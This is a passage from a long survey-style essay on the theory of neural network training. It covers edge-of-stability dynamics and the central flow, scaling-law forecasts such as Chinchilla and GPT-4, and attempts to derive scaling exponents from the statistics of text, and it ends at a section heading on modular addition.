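The averaging assumes that the oscillation is much faster than everything else. Berthier derived the central flow in a limit where this is true, with the valley's walls much steeper than its floor. If the floor is ε times as steep as the walls, the weights oscillate at every step, the sharpness cycles over about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier describes the derivation as formal, not a proof. It also assumes that the path stays within the stable region.

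That assumption can fail if the valley floor has no sideways slope. In that case, x shrinks almost to nothing while the sharpness is low, and the sharpness then climbs far past the threshold before the oscillation is large enough to stop it. In Berthier's simulation of such a case, the reaction was so strong that training diverged. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some sideways disturbance, such as noise or rounding errors, to hold.

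### How closely it tracks real networks

Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the flow with actual training on six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a transformer for sequences and Mamba, a newer sequence model. The image models trained on part of CIFAR-10, and the others learned to sort. The optimizers were full-batch gradient descent, RMSProp (which is Adam without momentum) and a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all weights.

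In the vision transformer, the first direction became unstable at about step 2,900 and the second at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, whereas gradient descent with infinitely small steps ended up far from them. In a stretch with three unstable directions, the flow also predicted how strongly the weights oscillated along each, although the individual swings looked erratic. It reproduced the smoothed loss curves of all the designs at several learning rates.

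The flow's errors grow with the learning rate. It is also less accurate for networks with components whose slope changes abruptly, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and it tends to do worse with cross-entropy than with squared error. Large spikes during training can make it inaccurate. The biggest practical limit is the amount of computation, because every step of the simulation requires the sharpest directions and some third derivatives of the loss. This is why all the tests used small networks.

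The central flow also leaves out the cycles in sharpness by construction. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own equation, so that this size lags behind the sharpness. The resulting flow reproduces the initial overshoot in sharpness and the fading swings that follow. In a test on a convolutional network, the two flows were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent, so the added detail changed the long-term path very little.

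### Small batches and language models

Developers rarely use full batches. They compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the sharpness no longer settles at a value predictable from the learning rate. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) argue that the batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's loss along its own gradient, settles at 2/η instead.

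Measurements in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) fit this only roughly. The threshold was 200. With batches of 100 examples, the batch sharpness reached about 183 and the ordinary sharpness was about 200. With full batches, the ordinary sharpness was 208. Since batch sharpness and ordinary sharpness were both near the threshold, this experiment can't show that batch sharpness is the right quantity.

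In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for instability directly, so they didn't have to choose a measure. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 to 787 million weights, trained with AdamW. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at different learning rates. In one example the simulation remained stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, so the model was close to the edge of stability.

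Many but not all checkpoints gave similar results. The models left the edge of stability when the learning rate dropped far enough, as it usually does late in training, and they didn't reach it with small batches. When the learning rate was much too high, they went well beyond it. At a peak rate of 0.04, the simulation already diverged at about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was worse.

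Cai and colleagues also had to handle directions in which the loss curves downwards. Gradient descent on a quadratic approximation diverges along these directions at any learning rate, so before each simulation they added just enough curvature to cancel the negative curvature. Real training remained stable despite it, which is a second way the quadratic approximation fails.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a proxy for sharpness that takes less compute, and reports both the rise and the plateau in models with up to 7 billion weights. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026), however, finds that when a model with 130 million weights is trained with the optimizer Muon, two measures of curvature separate and approach different thresholds.

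The link between learning rate and sharpness has a possible use. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), language models forget less during later fine-tuning if they were pretrained with larger learning rates and a shorter learning-rate decay at the end. An optimizer that explicitly lowers sharpness has a similar effect, which supports the idea that lower sharpness reduces forgetting. Whether flatter solutions also generalize better is disputed.

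### A prediction that costs more than the experiment

These studies show that the edge of stability matters for large models, but they don't predict the path the weights take during training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues leave open whether a central flow exists for random batches.

The central flow is a strong result within its range because it predicts the whole average path of training from the initial weights, the learning rate and the loss function, without any constants fitted to the run. It also predicts the size of the oscillations and the loss curves. The plateau at 2/η doesn't count as a prediction, because researchers had already observed it and the derivation assumes it, although self-stabilization explains it when one direction is unstable.

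The central flow is of little use for forecasting, however, because simulating it takes more computation than training the network. μP, by contrast, is useful in practice but only partly explained. The central flow's benefit is that researchers can change a single term and see what difference it makes. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the pull towards lower sharpness from the flow for RMSProp, the weights moved into sharper regions, the steps became smaller and the loss fell more slowly. This suggests that RMSProp is fast partly because it steers away from sharp regions, as well as adjusting to the curvature it meets. Because they changed the flow and not RMSProp itself, this conclusion depends on how accurate the flow is.

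The theory takes the rise in sharpness as given and doesn't explain it. In the example, the tilt of the valley was an assumption. In a real network the tilt must come from the architecture and the data, but the derivation uses neither and would be the same for photographs, text or random labels. One would still have to test the weights at the end of the flow on new data to find out whether they generalize. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, alongside laws of physics such as Hooke's and Kepler's. That description still fits the rise in sharpness, but the plateau now has a mechanism to explain it.

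The central flow is an effective theory of full-batch training in small, smooth networks. It meets the standard of advance prediction in that setting, but it requires too much computation for practical forecasting. It provides no guarantee on error and no mechanistic account of what the network has learned.

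## Forecasting a large training run from small ones

Simulating the central flow takes more computation than the training run it describes. Developers of language models forecast a run with far less computation, using the method that Rosenfeld and colleagues applied to image classifiers. The developers fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and extend it to the size they plan to train. Scaling laws have accurately predicted the loss of very large models, but they predict particular skills less reliably, and each law applies to only one way of training.

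### A curve through three small runs

A common form relates the loss L to the training compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches. Language has such a floor because several words can follow almost any beginning of a sentence. The rest is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets its size, and the exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks.

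Suppose a run with 1 unit of compute ends at a loss of 3.6, a run with 100 units at 2.8 and a run with 10,000 units at 2.4. The loss fell by 0.8 and then by 0.4. If the drop keeps halving with every hundredfold increase, the remaining drops of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on will add up to 0.4. The floor E is therefore 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, and a is 3.6 − 2.0 = 1.6. Since 100^(−b) = ½, b is about 0.15. For a run with 100 million units, 10,000 times the largest one so far, the law predicts a loss of 2.0 + 1.6/16 = 2.1.

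Three runs are just enough to determine the three constants, so real forecasts use more runs and look for the best overall fit. Small errors can still change the forecast. If the third run had ended at 2.42, the forecast would be 2.15 and the floor 2.08. Leaving out the floor causes a larger error, since a pure power law through the first and third runs predicts 1.6.

### How much to spend on size and how much on data

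In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss of language models follows power laws in model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formulas included no minimum loss. With plenty of data, the loss of a model with N weights fell as N^(−0.076), so ten times as many weights lowered it by 16 percent. They also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model more than five times as large, trained on less than twice as much text.

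Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their fits, for N weights and D training tokens, was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The same company, DeepMind, had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of that size, Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts.

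Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 result of Kaplan and colleagues to a learning-rate schedule that was not adapted to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced both groups' results in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found other causes for the difference. The 2020 study left the last layer out of its compute count, warmed up the learning rate for too long in small models, and did not tune the optimizer separately for each model size. Its scaling law fitted the data well, but the slope partly reflected how the smallest models were trained.

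The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data points from a figure by Hoffmann and colleagues and refitted the same formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, a change about twice as large as the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Curves with different floors can be almost indistinguishable over the range of the data.

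### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecast of a single run is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and it was very close.

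OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using models trained with at most one thousandth of its compute. It forecast the average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. This quantity is infinite if a model never succeeds, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI's report shows the forecast for one group, which was accurate. It describes most of the other forecasts as almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

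Another task tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time or by how it happened to turn out. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

### From loss to task scores

Sudden gains on a task sometimes come from the way researchers score it, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its score goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model improved steadily. A score with partial credit is easier to extrapolate, but someone who needs the whole answer to be right still has to convert the forecast into whole-answer accuracy, which magnifies small errors.

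In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted task accuracy in two steps. They predicted the loss on a task's correct answers from the size of the model and its data, and then predicted accuracy from that loss. The small models took about 1 percent of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion weights. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four others, where scores were often noisier, the average error was 6.9 points.

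These results may be better than one should expect for a random task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published results for 46 tasks and found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39 percent of cases. On the remaining tasks, performance got worse with scale, jumped abruptly, changed direction, was too noisy or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different collection of text, could completely change the trend.

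The link weakens further because developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

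The research group Epoch AI found that this change in training also broke trends in capability over time. It compared several trend curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

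A model's loss can in principle be a completely unreliable guide to its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens in ordinary text, so its loss is infinite.

### The break of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Like the loss in the GPT-4 forecast, these losses are measured on OpenAI's own code. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity, the quantity Pachocki charted, is the usual −ln p loss averaged over tokens.

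overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, fits two connected straight lines to models' pretraining losses against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit estimates four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from at most 13 models, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

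Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. In the three-run example, a developer who multiplied compute by 100 every three years would see the loss fall by 0.8 in the first three years, 0.4 in the next three and 0.2 in the three after that. For the loss to fall seven times faster at the same distance from the floor, the logarithm of compute would have to grow seven times faster. A developer who had been quadrupling compute every year would have to start multiplying it by 4⁷, or about 16,000, every year.

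Such a jump is less strange if compute had not been growing steadily beforehand. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could use accumulated research and spare compute at the same time. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. This account fits the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

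OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so more compute and better methods would look the same on it. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead. All the models would then lie on one curve if only compute had changed, while newer models would lie below the old curve if the methods had improved.

Improvements in method can be large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han combined public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Better data was worth as much as 12.0 times the compute, and better model recipes 3.7 times. They measured this with benchmark scores because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. In the three-run example, a twelvefold gain in efficiency would remove 31 percent of the reducible loss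 without additional compute.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little or even do harm in small runs but become more useful as compute grows. A developer who tested such a method only on small models might reject it.

Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If the new method used 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than two years of progress at the earlier rate, so it could have hidden real progress and made the first slope too flat. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this change alone would not explain why the loss began to fall quickly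 in 2026. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the shape of the chart.

The break does not refute any scaling law for a single recipe, because such a law relates loss to compute and does not include the date. OpenAI could extrapolate to GPT-4 because it trained the small models in the same way. Its curve therefore can't be used to predict the loss of models trained by other methods in 2026. Forecasting the next run is much easier than forecasting the next few years, which also requires predicting what researchers will invent.

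### When a forecast counts as a test

A forecast tests a theory only if the forecast could easily have been wrong. It has to be precise and stated beforehand. It should also lie outside the range of the data used for fitting, be more accurate than a naive extrapolation, and follow from the theory rather than from a fit.

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget before they trained Chinchilla, so the comparison could have proved them wrong. OpenAI also made its GPT-4 forecasts before it knew the results, but it published both together, so readers have to trust its account of the timing and can't tell whether other forecasts failed. Lourie and colleagues examined trends from finished experiments, where even a perfect fit is not a forecast. Explanations of the 2026 break also came after the results, so they aren't forecasts either.

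The precision of a forecast is hard to judge because losses lie in a narrow range. If the forecast in the three-run example is 2.1 and the result is 2.15, the error is about 2 percent. But the reducible loss is 50 percent higher than predicted, and the developer could have reached 2.15 with about one fifteenth of the compute. The error should therefore be compared with the reducible loss, although the reducible loss depends on an uncertain floor.

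Forecasts of a model's abilities are often too vague to be proved wrong. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without specifying which ones. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The GPT-4 forecasts went beyond the fitted range by a factor of 10,000 in compute for the loss and 1,000 for the programming problems. Chinchilla had more than four times as many weights as the largest models used in the fit. A new training recipe is also outside the fitted range, even at a familiar amount of compute, and no scaling law discussed here has passed a test on a new recipe.

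For a smooth curve, even a naive forecast may be good, so the chosen formula should be compared with simpler ones fitted to the same small runs. In the example, the forecast is 2.1 or 1.6 depending on whether the formula includes a floor, so a large run would show whether the floor was needed. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives no such comparison, so it is hard to tell how much its particular formula contributed. Epoch AI did compare rival curves on unseen data, but its curves describe progress over time rather than the result of one run.

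None of these forecasts was derived from a theory of training. Their constants come from the small runs. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings. The central flow does better on this condition, but only for small networks.

Scaling laws meet the standard of advance prediction for the loss of a large model trained by a fixed recipe, and for some task scores. They are at most the beginning of an effective theory, because they describe large-scale behavior without providing a mechanistic explanation or a guarantee.

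## Deriving a scaling exponent from the statistics of text: does the theory need a theory of data?

In 2026, researchers derived the exponent of a scaling law for small language models from two statistics of their training text. If such derivations hold up, some of what theorists want to know about networks may be a property of their training data.

### No learner is best at everything

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, shows why the theory must describe the data in some way. Averaged over all possible tasks, every learning method does equally well on inputs it has not seen. For example, there are 16 ways to label four photographs "cat" or "dog". Once a learner has seen three of the labels, only two of the 16 ways remain, one for each label of the fourth photograph. Any guess is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the average accuracy is 50 percent.

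Randomly labeled images are a task drawn at random from all possible tasks, and networks that memorized the labels did no better than guessing on new images. Real tasks are a tiny and unusual subset of possible tasks, and a network generalizes on them only if its inductive bias suits them.

The theorem doesn't specify which features of the data matter. Simon and colleagues list some that many data sets share. Word frequencies in most languages follow Zipf's law: the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Images and sounds also follow power laws, and both images and texts consist of parts made of smaller parts. To explain generalization, a theory would have to show how to calculate a network's error from such features.

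### An artificial language with a known structure

Theorists often begin with artificial data whose structure they control. In the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta, Wyart and co-authors introduced in 2024, each example starts as a class label. A randomly chosen set of rules gives several ways to replace the label with a short group of symbols, then several ways to replace each of those symbols, and so on. The learner sees only the final string and must work out the label.

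Suppose each symbol can be replaced by any of four pairs, and there are three rounds of replacement. Turning the label into 8 symbols takes 7 choices, so each class has 4⁷ = 16,384 possible strings. A deep network needs only about 4³ = 64 examples per class. Pairs that can replace the same symbol have the same statistical relation to the label, and a network can group them once it has enough examples to distinguish this relation from chance. It can then treat each group as a single symbol and repeat the process one level up. Shallow networks and kernel methods don't build on these groups, and they need far more examples.

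Real languages do not follow a random set of rules with a fixed number of levels. But the central step, that a correlation becomes usable once it rises above the noise, does not depend on those rules.

### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) applied this step to ordinary text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They studied the data-limited regime, where the model is large enough and trained long enough that only the amount of text limits its performance.

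Suppose "umbrella" often appears ten tokens after "rain". A model can learn this only if its training text contains the combination clearly more often than chance would produce it. For two tokens μ and ν, the correlation at distance n is

C(n) = (share of positions where ν comes n tokens after μ) − (share of μ) × (share of ν)

With one entry for every pair of tokens, these correlations form a large table. The strongest pattern in it, which its largest singular value measures, weakens with distance roughly as n^(−β). Shares estimated from P training tokens have random errors of about 1/√P. Leaving out constants, a model can detect correlations at distance n when

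n^(−β) > 1/√P, which means P > n^(2β)

So the greatest distance at which earlier tokens are still useful is

n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

If β is 0.88, a model needs 2^1.76, or about 3.4 times, as much text to look back twice as far.

The other statistic describes how much a longer view helps. Let H(n) be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. It falls towards a floor H∞ as n grows:

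H(n) − H∞ ≈ n^(−γ)

If γ is 0.325, seeing twice as far removes about 20 percent of the remaining gap. Now assume that the model makes nearly perfect use of the tokens within its range. Its loss is then close to H(n*), and substituting n* gives

loss − H∞ ≈ P^(−γ/(2β))

Both numbers in the exponent describe the text, and neither comes from fitting the learning curve.

### Prediction and measurement

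Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. For γ, they trained a model on as much of the text as possible and measured how its loss fell as it was given more preceding tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The last two rows of the table give 95 percent confidence intervals for the exponents of the actual learning curves.

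| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points (TinyStories) or all 8 (WikiText) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, though not exact. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as the fit includes larger training sets, and the midpoint of the last interval, about 0.16, is below the predicted range. According to the predictions, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for WikiText.

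The theory also predicts how the loss curve changes with the number of preceding tokens. On TinyStories, the curve for the loss after 16 tokens should have the same shape as the curve after 4, but with 4^1.76 ≈ 11 times as much training text and losses 36 percent lower. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves for different numbers of preceding tokens by the predicted factors, the curves nearly coincided. This is a stricter test than matching a single slope, because the shapes of many curves have to match.

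One model, a LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories, passed the test less cleanly. Its curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, not at the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the network's overall learning curve fitted the original prediction of 0.185.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The weakest step is the assumption that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its range. If the loss from imperfect use of that context falls as P^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues tested the assumption for a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories and found that, with up to 12 preceding tokens, its predictions improved fast enough. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods to improve too slowly. Convolutional networks, however, learn some artificial hierarchical data faster than the formula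 predicts, because they apply what they learn at one position to all the others.

The tests were also small. Even the largest training sets let the models use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas developers train current models on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, correlations decline at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the β in the table describes only the shorter distances. If the theory is right, the scaling exponent should change once models have enough training data to use longer contexts, which larger training runs could test.

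Using trained models to estimate γ makes the prediction less independent than it appears. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. An older estimate, from compressing mostly news articles, was 0.23. But the central value for WikiText comes from only three points, and anyone forecasting a training run would first have to train a good model on similar text. The formula also gives only the exponent, so the coefficient and the floor would still have to be fitted.

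Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and the learning curves with straight lines on logarithmic scales, which amounts to setting the floor, H∞, to zero. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can reduce a fitted exponent to less than half its proper value. In the earlier example of three training runs, the exponent was 0.15 with a floor and would be 0.044 without one. Here the omission affects both the prediction and the measurement, so their agreement is still some evidence for the theory, but the omission makes 0.185 hard to compare with exponents from other studies.

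### Other sources of power laws

Several theories derive power laws from other properties of data. Sharma and Kaplan's theory uses geometry. Photographs of a face contain thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways, such as angle and lighting, so they lie near a surface with a small number of dimensions, d. If D examples are spread evenly over this surface, neighbors are about D^(−1/d) apart. A hundred times as many examples shrink the gaps tenfold if d is 2, but only by a factor of 1.6 if d is 10. A network that interpolates between examples should therefore improve faster with more data when d is small. But Barkeshli and colleagues point out that sequences of discrete tokens don't form an obvious surface.

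Michaud and co-authors proposed in 2023 that networks learn many separate skills, starting with those they need most often. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², then once a network has learned the first K skills, the combined frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/K. The loss therefore falls as a power law, with an exponent set by how quickly the frequencies decline, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

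Scaling laws can also be derived from word frequencies. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a model that predicts each token from the one before it and represents tokens by fixed random lists of numbers. They used the vocabulary size and the exponent in Zipf's law to derive how the model's error falls as these lists get longer, and the curves closely matched experiments on real text. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022), the power law comes from how strongly the data vary in different directions, much as in the learning curves of kernel methods. This pattern of variation ends somewhere in any real data set, and the model then stops improving.

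Liu and Gore (2026) disagree with all of these. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they argue that the way networks work determines the exponents and that the details of the data mainly change the coefficients. One of their mechanisms is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. For random directions in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m, so this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the network's width.

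Another mechanism involves softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, explain how it can produce a power law:

1. To give a nearly certain answer, softmax needs large scores. Let s be their typical size.
2. When s is large, only close calls between the two best options still add to the loss. Their share is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.
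3. The slope of 1/s is proportional to 1/s², so gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s².
4. As a result, s grows as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as time^(−1/3).

If a model sees its text only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the exponent for data should also be about 1/3. Two published fits to the Chinchilla experiments gave 0.28 and 0.37. Attention heads select which earlier tokens a model uses. In the Pythia language models, the scores of some heads grew at about the predicted rate but the final layer's scores did not, so Liu and colleagues think attention is the bottleneck.

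Barkeshli and colleagues have the most direct evidence that power laws in the data aren't necessary for the loss to follow one. They connected about 8,000 points at random with 50,000 links and trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk along the links. No point was much more common than the others, and neither the network of points nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the results much better than exponential curves.

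The power law itself is less surprising than it sounds, because counting how often each step occurs would already give errors that shrink as 1/D. Exponents other than 1, such as 0.75, are harder to explain.

### Experiments that would separate them

Some of these explanations concern the width of the network and others the amount of text or the number of training steps, so they can't all be tested against one number, and more than one may be right.

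Training the same network on different text would test Cagnetta and colleagues' view against Liu and Gore's. The exponent should follow γ/(2β) if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, and stay near 1/3 if Liu and Gore are. Existing results weakly favor Cagnetta and colleagues. Fits to eight points for each collection give exponents of 0.173 to 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.147 to 0.161 for WikiText. These ranges don't overlap, but the fits didn't account for the loss floor, and two curves with the same exponent and different floors can have different slopes on a logarithmic plot.

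Researchers could also vary the number of training steps and the amount of distinct text separately. Liu and Gore suspect that the limit is the number of steps, so more passes over a large and varied collection of text should keep lowering the loss. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, extra passes stop helping once the model has used the correlations that P tokens can reveal. Replacing softmax would test the proposed one-third law, and making rare skills more common in artificial data would test Michaud and co-authors' theory.

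Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on progressively simpler text. The simplest had the same frequencies of neighboring pairs of tokens as English, without any longer-range structure. The exponent for model size rose from 0.50 on text generated by a two-layer transformer to 0.98 on the simplest text, while the exponent for data stayed close to 0.5. So the structure of the text clearly affects the exponent for model size but has little effect on the exponent for data, at least in two-layer networks.

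Training also affects the exponent. On ordinary web text, the exponent for model size was about 0.35 with the usual scaling of weights and learning rates and 0.50 with μP, although the batch size and context length also differed. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that an exponent can depend on whether the network learns features and on how researchers prepared the data.

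### Structure that a limited learner can find

A theory of data needs a way to measure structure, and the usual measures of information don't distinguish structure from noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose one that does. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, take the one that minimizes

length of the program + bits needed to encode the data with its help

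The first term is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this much computation can extract. The second is what still looks random to that learner. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. They use either the loss curve, as in the bounds for language models, or a slower and more rigorous method.

One test used rows of 64 black or white cells. A rule determines each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors, and language models had to predict the row 48 steps later. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly and had little to learn from it, while on rule 30 they made no progress. On rule 54 they kept improving and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, so we can't tell how much a limited learner can learn from data by looking at the length of the program that generates it.

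The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but gave them higher epiplexity. After further training, these models were better at judging who was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. Among the kinds of data compared, text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable.

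Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, but not what that structure is or which tasks it will help with, so it can't replace β and γ in a derivation. It also depends on the learner. When Finzi and colleagues gave models more computation on rule 54, the measured structure rose, then dropped abruptly once a model could simulate the rule step by step instead of using complicated shortcuts.

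### Data, learning or both

In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, an online review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, one commenter argues that the theory of learning is already sophisticated, so its limited relevance to the best language models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

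The reviewer replies that the no-free-lunch theorem supports the opposite conclusion just as well, since a rock does not generalize whatever data it receives. The reviewer also doubts that the failures of one kind of theory are a reason to expect the other to succeed. Simon and colleagues want theories of both the structure in data and how networks learn it, and regard both as parts of learning mechanics.

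The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues makes this third position more precise. The exponent is the smaller of δ, which depends on both the learner and the text, and γ/(2β), which depends on the text alone. When δ is larger, statistics of the text are enough to derive the exponent. But predicting which networks meet this condition requires a theory of learning, and so far researchers can only check it by experiment. If Liu and Gore are right, the roles are nearly reversed, and the network sets the exponents while the data set the coefficients. In both cases, a theory of data alone could not predict the loss.

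The derivation is the beginning of an effective theory of how small language models improve with more text. It comes close to predicting one exponent in advance, although estimating γ requires a trained model. It gives no guarantee on error and does not explain the mechanism by which a model uses the context within its range.

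## A network that learned modular addition: do accounts of single networks add up to a theory?

In 2023, researchers looked inside a small network and worked out nearly the whole algorithm it had learned for modular addition. Few mechanistic accounts of a trained network are as complete. But this one describes a single network and a single task, so its value for a theory depends on how much of it applies to other networks and tasks.

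### A late jump from memorizing to generalizing

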